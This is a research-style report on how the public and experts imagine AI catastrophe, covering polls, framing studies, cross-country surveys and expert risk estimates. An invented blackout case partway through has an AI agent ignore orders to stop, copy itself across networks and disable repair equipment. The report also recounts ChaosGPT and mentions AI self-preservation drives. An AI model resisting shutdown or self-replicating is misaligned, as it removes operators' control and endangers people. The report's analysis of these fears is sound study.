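| Very worried, slightly more about AI itself | 33 | 8 | 9 | AI acting alone |
| Hardly worried | 12 | 2 | 1 | Misuse |
| No opinion | 15 | None | None | None |

Here the same 73 people are worried about both misuse and AI acting alone. When people must choose one, misuse still leads by 19 points, but 12 of the 52 people who chose it are hardly worried about either danger.

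A poll that asks about each danger separately avoids this problem. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do it. Since both groups are majorities of the same sample, some people must worry about both. Quinnipiac found the same order, but its 33% figure alone could suggest that only a minority fear autonomous AI.

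People who rank misuse first may still want protection from AI acting on its own. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

Forced choices are still useful because people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about the rest, so separate ratings often come out high for everything. A government with a limited budget needs to know what voters would put first. AI experts are divided over the same choice. But the ranking may depend on how pollsters ask. When Pew asked an open-ended question about AI's risks, people mentioned human control of AI more often than bad uses, the reverse of Quinnipiac's order. However, Pew counted inaccurate information separately, and some of those answers were probably about people spreading lies on purpose.

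"Humans using AI" is also a broad category. It covers a teenager with a voice-cloning app, a terrorist, and a government that uses AI against its own citizens. Someone thinking of a foreign army and someone thinking of phone fraud would give Quinnipiac the same answer. According to CBS News, a large share of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

### How one person can hold both views

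The FrameWorks Institute describes two cultural mindsets that lead people to different answers about who is to blame. In the "AI versus humans" mindset, people see AI as a rival, as in the takeover picture. They expect it to replace workers and make everyone lazier, and they think it is far more independent of its makers than it is. In the "bad actors, not rigged systems" mindset, people see AI as an objective tool that exists to make life better. If it does harm, they assume someone misused it, and they blame that person rather than the technology, the company or the market.

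These mindsets contradict each other, since AI can't be both a rival and a neutral tool. But the institute says that everyone holds several mindsets, some of them competing, and that what matters is how strong each one is and how people apply it to a given subject.

The same person can blame people for misusing AI or fear AI acting on its own, depending on whether the story he hears has a human culprit. Suppose a man hears that a swindler cloned his neighbour's voice and got £2,000 out of her mother. He blames the swindler and thinks no worse of the software. That evening he watches a news item about an AI model that broke out of a test environment, and says machines will soon be in charge, though his opinion of AI hasn't changed since he heard the first story.

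The wording of a poll question could have the same effect. Quinnipiac's option about humans using AI presents the technology as a tool and people as the culprits. Its question about whether future AI systems could threaten human survival presents AI as the threat and mentions no user. At least 25% of adults (73 + 52 − 100) were concerned about AI threatening human survival and also chose humans as the greater danger. Those answers can be consistent, because people could use AI to threaten human survival. Nobody seems to have tested which wording brings out which mindset, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

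Some survey questions cover both misuse and AI acting on its own. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could "be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, for instance by developing weapons "or blackmailing users". Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% weren't sure. "Used" suggests that a person is responsible, but an AI that blackmails its users sounds like it is acting on its own, so the answers don't show which of these the 63% had in mind.

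The FrameWorks Institute also says that the "bad actors" mindset leads people to underestimate the need to regulate the industry. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Opinion may have changed since the institute did its research, most of which is at least three years old. People also find it easier to agree with a pollster that safety standards are a good idea than to think of them unprompted. And the mindset could persist in a modified form, because someone who distrusts a chief executive may see him as one more bad actor and assume that a better executive would solve the problem.

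### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

The institute also looked for messages that would make people see AI as something humans control. One message begins by defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adds that it doesn't have awareness or consciousness like humans do. This seemed to reassure people in focus groups and interviews who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over.

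The evidence comes from small groups. The FrameWorks Institute reports that 36 people took part in its focus groups, held in six online sessions in August 2023. A year later, it interviewed 50 people using texts that contained the statement about consciousness. The texts also discussed powerful corporations, biased data or the people who build AI, and any of these topics could have helped shift the discussion away from takeover. Neither the focus groups nor the interviews had a comparison group.

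The institute did run survey experiments with comparison groups, on 7,867 adults, but it did not ask about a takeover. The closest measure was agreement that AI doesn't need humans. Two of the messages combined the statement about consciousness with a description of the people who select the data, design the system and check its results. People who read these messages scored about 4% and 6% lower on that measure than people who read nothing.

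Even if the reassurance is real, it only shows what affects people's fear, not whether the fear is justified. A chess program can trap a grandmaster's queen without being aware, and a system that competently pursues a goal could likewise get out of control without having any feelings about it. The message is a good answer to people who expect AI to become conscious and resent its makers, but it doesn't address the worry that software could ignore an order to stop. The institute wanted to shift attention from what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns" to bias and discrimination, so it counted calmer participants as a success.

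### Experiments on AI that acts independently

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which stories about AI usually combine. In four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and looks things up.

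Some participants read that Corion acts completely independently and can turn itself on at any time. In this version, when a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on, dropped its calculations and read about wind and heat instead. Others read that Corion can never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Everyone then read about a bad day at work, when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work late.

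The descriptions changed how autonomous participants in the first experiment thought Corion was. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the independent Corion's autonomy at 75 on average and the dependent one's at 12. They also answered three questions about the harm AI might do, such as whether "robots/AIs" may harm future generations, and three about banning advanced AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm, in standard deviations | p-value | Effect on support for bans |
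|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | 0.025 | None found |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.001 | None found |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.043 | None found |

(Experiment 2 varied only sentience. The effects for experiments 3 and 4 are calculated here from the published test statistics.)

Describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI in general as slightly more harmful. In the first experiment, the effect was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, it was so small that a randomly chosen reader of the version with the autonomous AI, Corion, would give a higher harm score than a randomly chosen reader of the other version only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

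Sentience had less consistent effects on fear. It raised perceived harm in the second experiment, but not in the third or fourth, where participants also learned whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who hear only that an AI has feelings assume it is also autonomous, and that this assumed autonomy alarms them. In the second experiment, participants who read that Corion could feel rated it about 37 points more autonomous than those who read that it couldn't, although both groups were told only about its senses and emotions. ChatGPT's release between the experiments may also have changed people's reactions.

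The FrameWorks message may calm people because they link feelings with independence, so when they hear that AI isn't conscious, they conclude that it can't act on its own. But AI agents with no known feelings already write and run computer code for hours with little supervision.

The experiments provide little evidence about how people imagine an AI catastrophe. Corion used its freedom to read about the weather, and many readers probably felt sorry for it after its hard day at work. An autonomous system that hid from its operators might have frightened them more. The experiments also included no version in which a person used Corion to hurt someone, so the results can't show whether people fear autonomy more than misuse.

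### Causes that the two-way choice leaves out

Some catastrophes would be accidents, with no malicious user and no AI agent pursuing its own plans. For example, software that helps run a power grid could misread a sensor and cut off a city's electricity in winter. When the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) introduced AI in a questionnaire, it mentioned the concern that AI programs "might unintentionally cause harm or be misused". This wording covers accidents and misuse, but applies less clearly to an AI that acts deliberately.

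Neither of Quinnipiac's answers covers a careless company that skips a safety test to save a month, because the company isn't trying to harm anyone. People still seem to see carelessness as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 US adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). About half thought serious harm was very likely if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. On that view, the company is at fault whether the harm comes from a criminal or from the AI itself.

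Competition can also lead careful people to take risks, because a company that tests for longer may lose business to rivals that don't. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted US companies to slow AI development and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of these people may be worried about this competition, while others may want more time to find a new job.

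Finally, a person could deliberately release an AI to cause a catastrophe and let it act on its own. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up a program called ChaosGPT, built on OpenAI's technology, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some threats on Twitter, but made no progress toward that goal. If a much more capable version succeeded, it would have carried out a person's intention while making every later decision itself.

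### A blackout with five causes

In this invented case, an AI company learns that a rival is about to launch a new agent, so it launches its own agent early and skips a month of safety tests. A criminal gang rents the company's agent under a false name and tells it to break into an electricity company, lock the computers and demand a ransom. The agent gets in through a flaw the electricity company has known about since the spring but hasn't fixed.

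When engineers start to disconnect the infected machines, the agent treats this as an obstacle to its task. It copies itself to neighbouring networks and disables the equipment that the engineers need to restore power. The gang, which only wanted money, orders it to stop, but it carries on. The blackout lasts three weeks in January, and thousands of people die.

Lawyers often begin with the "but for" test, which counts something as a cause if the harm wouldn't have happened without it:

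| Without this | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| The gang | Nobody sends the agent into the power grid |
| The agent's refusal to stop | The electricity company faces a ransom demand and a few bad days |
| The company's decision to skip the tests | Testers discover that the agent ignores orders to stop |
| The rival's launch | The company keeps to its schedule and runs the tests |
| The unrepaired flaw | The agent fails to get in |

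All five pass the test, which gives no way to rank them. Someone who had just read about the blackout could reasonably choose either answer in the Quinnipiac poll, because the gang began the extortion attempt but an AI that disobeyed the gang turned it into mass death.

The test can also clear someone who is plainly guilty. If a second gang had planned an identical attack for the next morning, the blackout would have happened without the first gang, so by this test the first gang didn't cause it. AI companies sometimes defend themselves similarly, saying that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing.

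The best answer depends on why someone is asking. A judge deciding whom to punish will care most about intentions and start with the gang. An engineer trying to prevent the next blackout might start with the flaw, which would have been cheapest to fix. A regulator might start with the missing tests. A pollster who asks only which danger is more concerning doesn't learn which of these purposes people have in mind.

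Courts have already dealt with a small case of a program getting out of its creator's control, though it involved no AI. In November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. It spread partly through security holes in widely used software. He seems to have meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far more often than he expected and overwhelmed thousands of computers. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged. Morris argued that he hadn't intended the damage. An appeal court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into the computers without permission.

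## Differences between groups and countries

Groups can differ in how much they worry about AI, or in how they think it would cause a catastrophe. Most surveys measure only the worry. Even if young people were twice as likely as old people to fear that AI will end humanity, both groups might still imagine robots doing it.

### Young and old Americans

In April 2023 YouGov found that 60% of Americans under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. But young people were more concerned about the end of the human race in general. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 62% of the youngest group and 29% of the oldest were concerned about it. The age gap was about as big for climate change, asteroids and alien invasions as for AI. It disappeared for nuclear weapons and world war, perhaps because older people remember the Cold War.

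The 2026 polls mostly ask about concerns milder than catastrophe, and young people still tend to be more negative. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among under-30s, the share rose from below the national figure (31%) to slightly above it (55%), according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026).

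The survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center comes closer to showing whether groups fear different things, because it asked about each area of life separately. These are the shares who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years, from the June and July 2026 wave:

| Area | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Democrats | Republicans | Non-users of AI | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
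| Privacy and data security | 72% | 64% | 74% | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| Jobs | 69% | 50% | 66% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Environment | 67% | 35% | 58% | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 66% | 57% | 66% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news | 63% | 43% | 57% | 45% | 57% | 49% |
| Education and skills | 51% | 29% | 46% | 33% | 49% | 31% |

The survey included only 213 people under 30 and 289 aged 65 or over, so chance could easily produce an age gap of up to about 11 points. The gaps for privacy and children's safety are smaller, but the gap for the environment is 32 points. This is partly because 23% of the oldest group weren't sure, compared with 5% of the youngest. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap is still about 25 points.

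Younger people also rank the harms differently. The generations differ most on the environment, which hardly appears in the usual stories of an AI catastrophe. Younger people put it almost level with jobs, while the oldest group puts it fifth out of six. Many younger people are presumably thinking of the electricity and water that data centres use, since 70% of under-30s oppose new data centres in their area.

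Poll results differ on whether younger people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University found in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic age group about jobs, which fits the table. But CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that their greater familiarity with AI may explain this. The table gives that explanation little support, because heavy users and non-users were equally negative about jobs.

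Young people also seem more hopeful about AI's effects. In another May poll, reported by YouGov (2026), 45% of under-30s thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

Worry about one's own job follows a different pattern. In the Annenberg centre's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 29% of those under 30 and 28% of those aged 50 to 64.

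### Politics and AI use

Democrats are more negative than Republicans in every row of the table, especially on the environment and jobs. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, more Democrats (46%) than Republicans (37%) were also concerned that a technology would end the human race, though the question didn't specify AI.

This gap may be recent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys, and many people may now associate AI with his administration and its allies in the industry. If so, the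 reversal reflects whom people trust, and their views of what AI could do may not have changed.

The parties agree more about what should happen. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported strict regulation, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes concern about jobs as bipartisan.

In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were probably younger, which could explain much of that gap. By 2026, the Annenberg centre found that 54% of non-users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two questions are very different, since a heavy user could think AI will probably do good and still see a small chance that it kills everyone. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of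 daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults.

### Why British men name nuclear weapons more often

Elsey and Moss's open-ended British survey is unusual in comparing what different groups wrote. Rethink Priorities reports that men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons as a cause of human extinction and less likely to name climate change. Men may also have named AI slightly more often, but the difference could easily be zero.

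Most people who wrote "nuclear war" were probably thinking of human leaders, so this difference doesn't show that men are more likely to picture AI launching missiles. It also doesn't show that women worry less about nuclear war. Each person could give only three answers, so if more women used one on climate change, they had less room for anything else.

The same limit may explain why voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't raised concerns about it. Elsey and Moss suggest that because these voters seldom named climate change, they had room to name a less obvious danger.

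More educated people named nuclear weapons more often, but education made no clear difference to whether people named AI. Older people were less likely to name climate change. The coefficient was −0.07 for every five years of age, so a 20-year age difference multiplies the odds by e^(−0.28), or about 0.76. If 58% of 45-year-olds named climate change, about 51% of otherwise similar 65-year-olds would.

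No published study appears to have coded how people think AI would cause a catastrophe and compared the answers by age, sex, education or politics. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) groups American adults by the pattern of risks and benefits they see in AI, and examines which demographic and ideological traits predict each pattern. Its results could show who expects many risks and few benefits, but not what events those people imagine.

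### Five countries sorted by attitude

Age and sex may be poor guides to how people imagine an AI catastrophe. *California AI Compass*, a study of Californians, found that attitudes to AI didn't divide neatly along demographic lines, and instead sorted people into five mindsets. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, took a similar approach in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

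Trippenbach and colleagues asked respondents to place themselves on 15 sliders, each running between two opposed statements about AI or the world in general. Many of the answers were correlated, so the researchers combined them into a smaller set of indices. They then used software to find clusters of people with similar scores. Adding clusters always improved the fit to the data, so they used a measure that penalises each additional cluster, and settled on 20 clusters.

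Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* picks out five of 20 groups because their members were more likely to take civic action and were also either more worried about some part of AI or more exposed to it at work. The five groups are Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

Two of these groups seem to fear different things. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI eagerly and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They worry mostly about their own work and money, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do. The Guardians are somewhat older, better off and socially progressive, and feel safer in their jobs. They worry about the wider world, with 57% concerned about AI making decisions in warfare and 54% about it doing so in politics.

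A Guardian may therefore more readily imagine a war, and an Urbanite unemployment. But these answers cover only topics, not how the harm would happen. The researchers also chose the groups partly because of what their members worried about, so they were bound to find worried people in them.

Across all five countries, women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents overall. Trippenbach and colleagues think poorer people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. That is plausible, but they may also be more concerned because they have less savings to live on if they lose their jobs.

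### Fears of AI in 20 countries

The most detailed international study of fear of AI is *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

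Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. To see whether chance could explain the gaps, the researchers built 20 imaginary countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. The averages for real countries varied far more than those for the imaginary ones. But AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 real countries, and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17.

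The researchers propose that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the qualities the job needs. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They then rated how much of each trait AI could ever have. Suppose a participant rates the fairness a good judge needs at 90 and the intelligence at 80, and thinks AI could reach 60 and 95. AI then meets her standard for intelligence but not for fairness. The number of traits for which AI meets the standard gives a score from 0 to 8, and a higher score should mean less fear.

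The prediction held for individuals but was very weak. Each extra trait that AI matched went with about one point less fear, and the score explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear between people. It explained 40% of the variation in average fear for each job in each country, because averaging over 500 people removes most of the personal quirks that make individuals hard to predict.

Much of that 40% comes from differences between jobs, such as the widespread fear of AI judges, rather than differences between countries. When Dong and colleagues allowed for some jobs being more frightening everywhere, the figure fell to 15%. The model also gives each country its own starting level of fear, so it mostly explains which jobs worry people within a country and explains much less about why Americans are more afraid than Japanese people overall. It failed in China, Japan and Turkey, the three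 least fearful countries, where a better match wasn't associated with less fear. The researchers had planned the test on individuals in advance but describe the country analysis as exploratory.

They also checked whether national wealth, religiosity, individualism and several other measures correlated with fear, and found no significant correlation for any job. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

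None of this concerns catastrophe. Someone afraid of an AI judge is probably imagining an unfair sentence.

### Rich countries are gloomier

Other surveys ask about AI in general, and they usually find that people in rich countries are more pessimistic. Ipsos, which polls 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous about it. In a global survey reported by GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, and Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers awareness of AI, concern or excitement about it, and trust in regulators across 25 countries. These surveys show where people are more worried about AI, but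 they reveal very little about what people expect to happen.

India is among the most optimistic countries in one survey and the most fearful in another. Both results could be accurate, because people can expect AI to make their country richer and still dread an AI doctor. Rankings of countries by attitude to AI therefore depend heavily on which question pollsters asked.

Anthropic's interviews with Claude users come closest to an international comparison of how people imagine an AI catastrophe, because the users described their concerns in their own words.

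| Concern | All regions | East Asia | Highest figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and privacy | 13% | 7% | Western Europe, 17% |
| Weak laws and oversight | 15% | 12% | Oceania, 19% |
| Declining mental skills | 16% | 18% | East Asia, 18% |
| Loss of meaning or creativity | 12% | 13% | East Asia, 13% |

(The last column covers only the regional figures that Anthropic gives in its text.)

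Anthropic concludes that people in the West worry about who controls AI, while people in East Asia worry more about what using it does to a person. The evidence is stronger for the difference over control. East Asian users mentioned surveillance about half as often as users overall, but they were only a point or two above average on lost skills and meaning. Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian figures probably reflect Japan, South Korea and Taiwan much more than China.

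### Do East Asians fear robots less?

According to a popular theory, countries imagine AI differently because of their stories and traditions. Western audiences grew up with Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator, while Japanese children had the heroic robot Astro Boy and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a boy with his problems. Shinto and Buddhism are also supposed to blur the line between people and objects, so that a machine with something like a spirit seems less unnatural.

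Japan and China were among the three least fearful countries in the 20-country study. Dong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians.

*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared about a million posts about chatbots and voice assistants from Twitter in the United States and Weibo in China. Chinese users wrote more about enjoyment and were generally positive. They described agents with a voice or a physical body as warmer and more competent. American users wrote more about what the agents were useful for and had mixed feelings.

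Having a body made machines seem warmer in China, even though a body is what makes them frightening in a robot uprising. Some of the warmth may come from the products people have and post about. Xiaoice, a well-known Chinese chatbot, is designed as a companion, whereas Siri and Alexa are designed as assistants. Weibo is also censored, and neither site's users represent their country. In both countries, the agents that seemed warm were the ones people felt good about, so the psychology may not differ much.

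Other evidence counts against the theory. Turkey was as relaxed as Japan and China in the 20-country study, without Astro Boy or Shinto. In Anthropic's interviews, the share of people who weren't positive about AI overall was 34.5% in both East Asia and North America. And when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about robots in the 2000s, the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive of all. (About half the participants came from online communities for fans of Sony's robot dog, so they weren't typical of anywhere.)

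Robot stories in East Asia and the West also differ less than the theory implies. *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots destroying humanity, was staged in Tokyo in 1924, and Americans have had friendly robots such as R2-D2 and WALL-E. Even if East Asians do fear robots less, there could be other reasons, such as Japan's shortage of workers or the Chinese government's promotion of AI. No study covered here tested whether people who knew the friendly stories were less afraid. Reasonably good evidence shows lower fear in Japan and China on some questions, but the cultural explanation is mostly a guess.

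### Why comparisons between countries are unreliable

Translation is one difficulty in comparing countries. Dong and colleagues used back-translation, in which one person translates the questions and another translates them back into English so that researchers can spot errors. This catches mistranslated words but not differences in what people associate with them. The usual Chinese word for robot, *jiqiren*, means "machine person" and also appears in the word for chatbot. A Chinese respondent who likes *jiqiren* may be thinking of software, while an American who dislikes robots may be thinking of a metal soldier.

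To give everyone the same idea of AI, Dong and colleagues showed a one-minute video that included a self-driving car, Siri and online adverts. They then excluded anyone who didn't know that AI can run both in a robot and on an ordinary computer. This makes the fear ratings easier to compare and also removes some of the differences in what people picture.

Online panels in poorer countries also tend to over-represent educated people in cities. If average fear is 60 in cities, where 35% of the population lives, and 45 in the countryside, the true national average is about 50. A panel that is 85% urban would give an average of about 58. In the 20-country study, where national averages ran from the low 50s to the mid-60s, an error that large could move a country most of the way up the ranking. Matching the samples to each population by age and gender, as that study did, wouldn't correct it.

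Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* finds that people in emerging economies report more AI training and literacy than people in rich ones. Online panels may also help to explain this difference, because they leave out people without internet access, including any who have never heard of AI.

People in different countries use rating scales differently. Some prefer the ends and others the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. Japanese respondents often choose the middle, and Japan's average fear rating is close to 50, the midpoint of the 0 to 100 scale. Part of the gap between Japan and the United States could therefore reflect how people use the scale rather than how afraid they are.

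Ranking the jobs within each person's answers avoids much of this problem, because someone who scores cautiously does so for every job. Dong and colleagues published their data partly so that others could do this. The near-universal fear of AI judges is therefore a more reliable finding than India's ranking above Japan.

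## How public pathways compare with expert threat models

Any comparison between the public and experts depends on who counts as an expert. A machine-learning researcher knows how to build AI systems but may never have studied how one could cause a catastrophe. A specialist in AI safety has studied that question for years, but may have chosen the job because the danger already seemed serious. A virologist probably knows more about pandemics than either of them.

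Estimates of the risk vary with which experts are asked. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields who were surveyed in 2012–14 put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at about 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at about 7%.

Experts also classify the dangers in different ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one scheme that divides them into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI, and another that divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It calls such categories fairly subjective. So there is no single expert account to compare the public's views with.

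### What worries AI researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on the 3,718 answers the team coded by hand. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, which put it outside the top ten.

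The 3.4% excludes closely related fears that were coded separately as "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). An answer could get more than one code, so the share of researchers who raised at least one of these four concerns is between 4% and about 10%.

These answers can be compared with those Americans gave the Pew Research Center in 2025. Pew's figures cover only people who rated AI's risks as high, so the last column converts them to shares of all adults.

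| Concern | AI researchers | Americans who rate the risks as high | The same people as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | 10.6% (malicious use) | 11% | 6% |
| False or inaccurate information | 8.8% | 18% | 10% |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 9% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 4.0% (alignment and control), 3.4% (existential risk) | 17% | 10% |
| Dependence or lost skills | 3.3% (overuse), 2.3% (deskilling) | 22% | 13% |

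The two teams asked different questions and used different codebooks, so small gaps between their results mean little. But the table shows that the public, if anything, raised loss of control more often than the researchers did. This contradicts the common assumption that experts worry about AI taking over while ordinary people worry about their jobs.

Asking people what worries them *most* also doesn't show how many think extinction is possible. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still write "deepfakes" because they already exist.

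### How likely researchers think extinction is

The best-known figures come from autumn 2023, so they are now history. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and gave different researchers different versions of the question:

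| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 3.4%, which measures what researchers think of first rather than what they can't rule out.

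The figure in the last row should be no higher than the one in the first, since losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But AI researchers, like the public in YouGov's findings, may find an outcome more believable when the question supplies a cause.

Grace's team asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and their answers looked much like the public's. Most chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for each of these scenarios: the spread of false information (86%), the manipulation of public opinion (79%) and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%).

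Only 15% of the people invited took part, and their forecasts were unstable. In 2023, researchers put the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task 13 years earlier than they had in 2022.

### Specialists disagree about the pathway

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, whose survey *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses, asked a question much closer to the subject of imagined pathways. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible:

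- a single hostile system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world
- many systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people lose theirs
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about
- AI causes or worsens a war between humans
- someone deliberately misuses AI

The specialists' median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario, and 20% for "other scenarios". Individuals disagreed much more than these medians suggest. For each scenario, at least one specialist put the probability at 70% or higher, and 89% of the specialists gave at least two scenarios no more than 10% each. They also weren't confident in their answers, with a median certainty rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

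The first scenario is the closest to a film plot, and 69% of respondents said they thought it less likely than they had when they entered the field. The survey is dated, since it took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, but it is still a good reason not to judge the public's pathways right or wrong against a single expert scenario.

The more recent *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about the beliefs behind these disagreements and found two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

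These clusters closely resemble the FrameWorks Institute's two cultural mindsets, AI as a neutral tool and AI as humanity's rival, although Field's experts tended towards one or the other instead of holding both. Thirty-five percent of the experts agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", so the idea of an off switch reassures some professionals as well as members of the public.

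Safety researchers strongly disagreed with that statement, giving it an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. However, all nine of Field's averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Most of the survey's safety researchers had also taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Safety researchers probably do differ from other experts, but this sample is too small to estimate by how much.

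### The same statements for experts and the public

The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison comes from Germany. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each development was and how risky it was for them personally, among other things. The researchers converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. The figures are average scores, so a likelihood of 57 doesn't mean that 57% of people expect something to happen.

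| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| makes society lazy | −4 | 27 | 10 | 38 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
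| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

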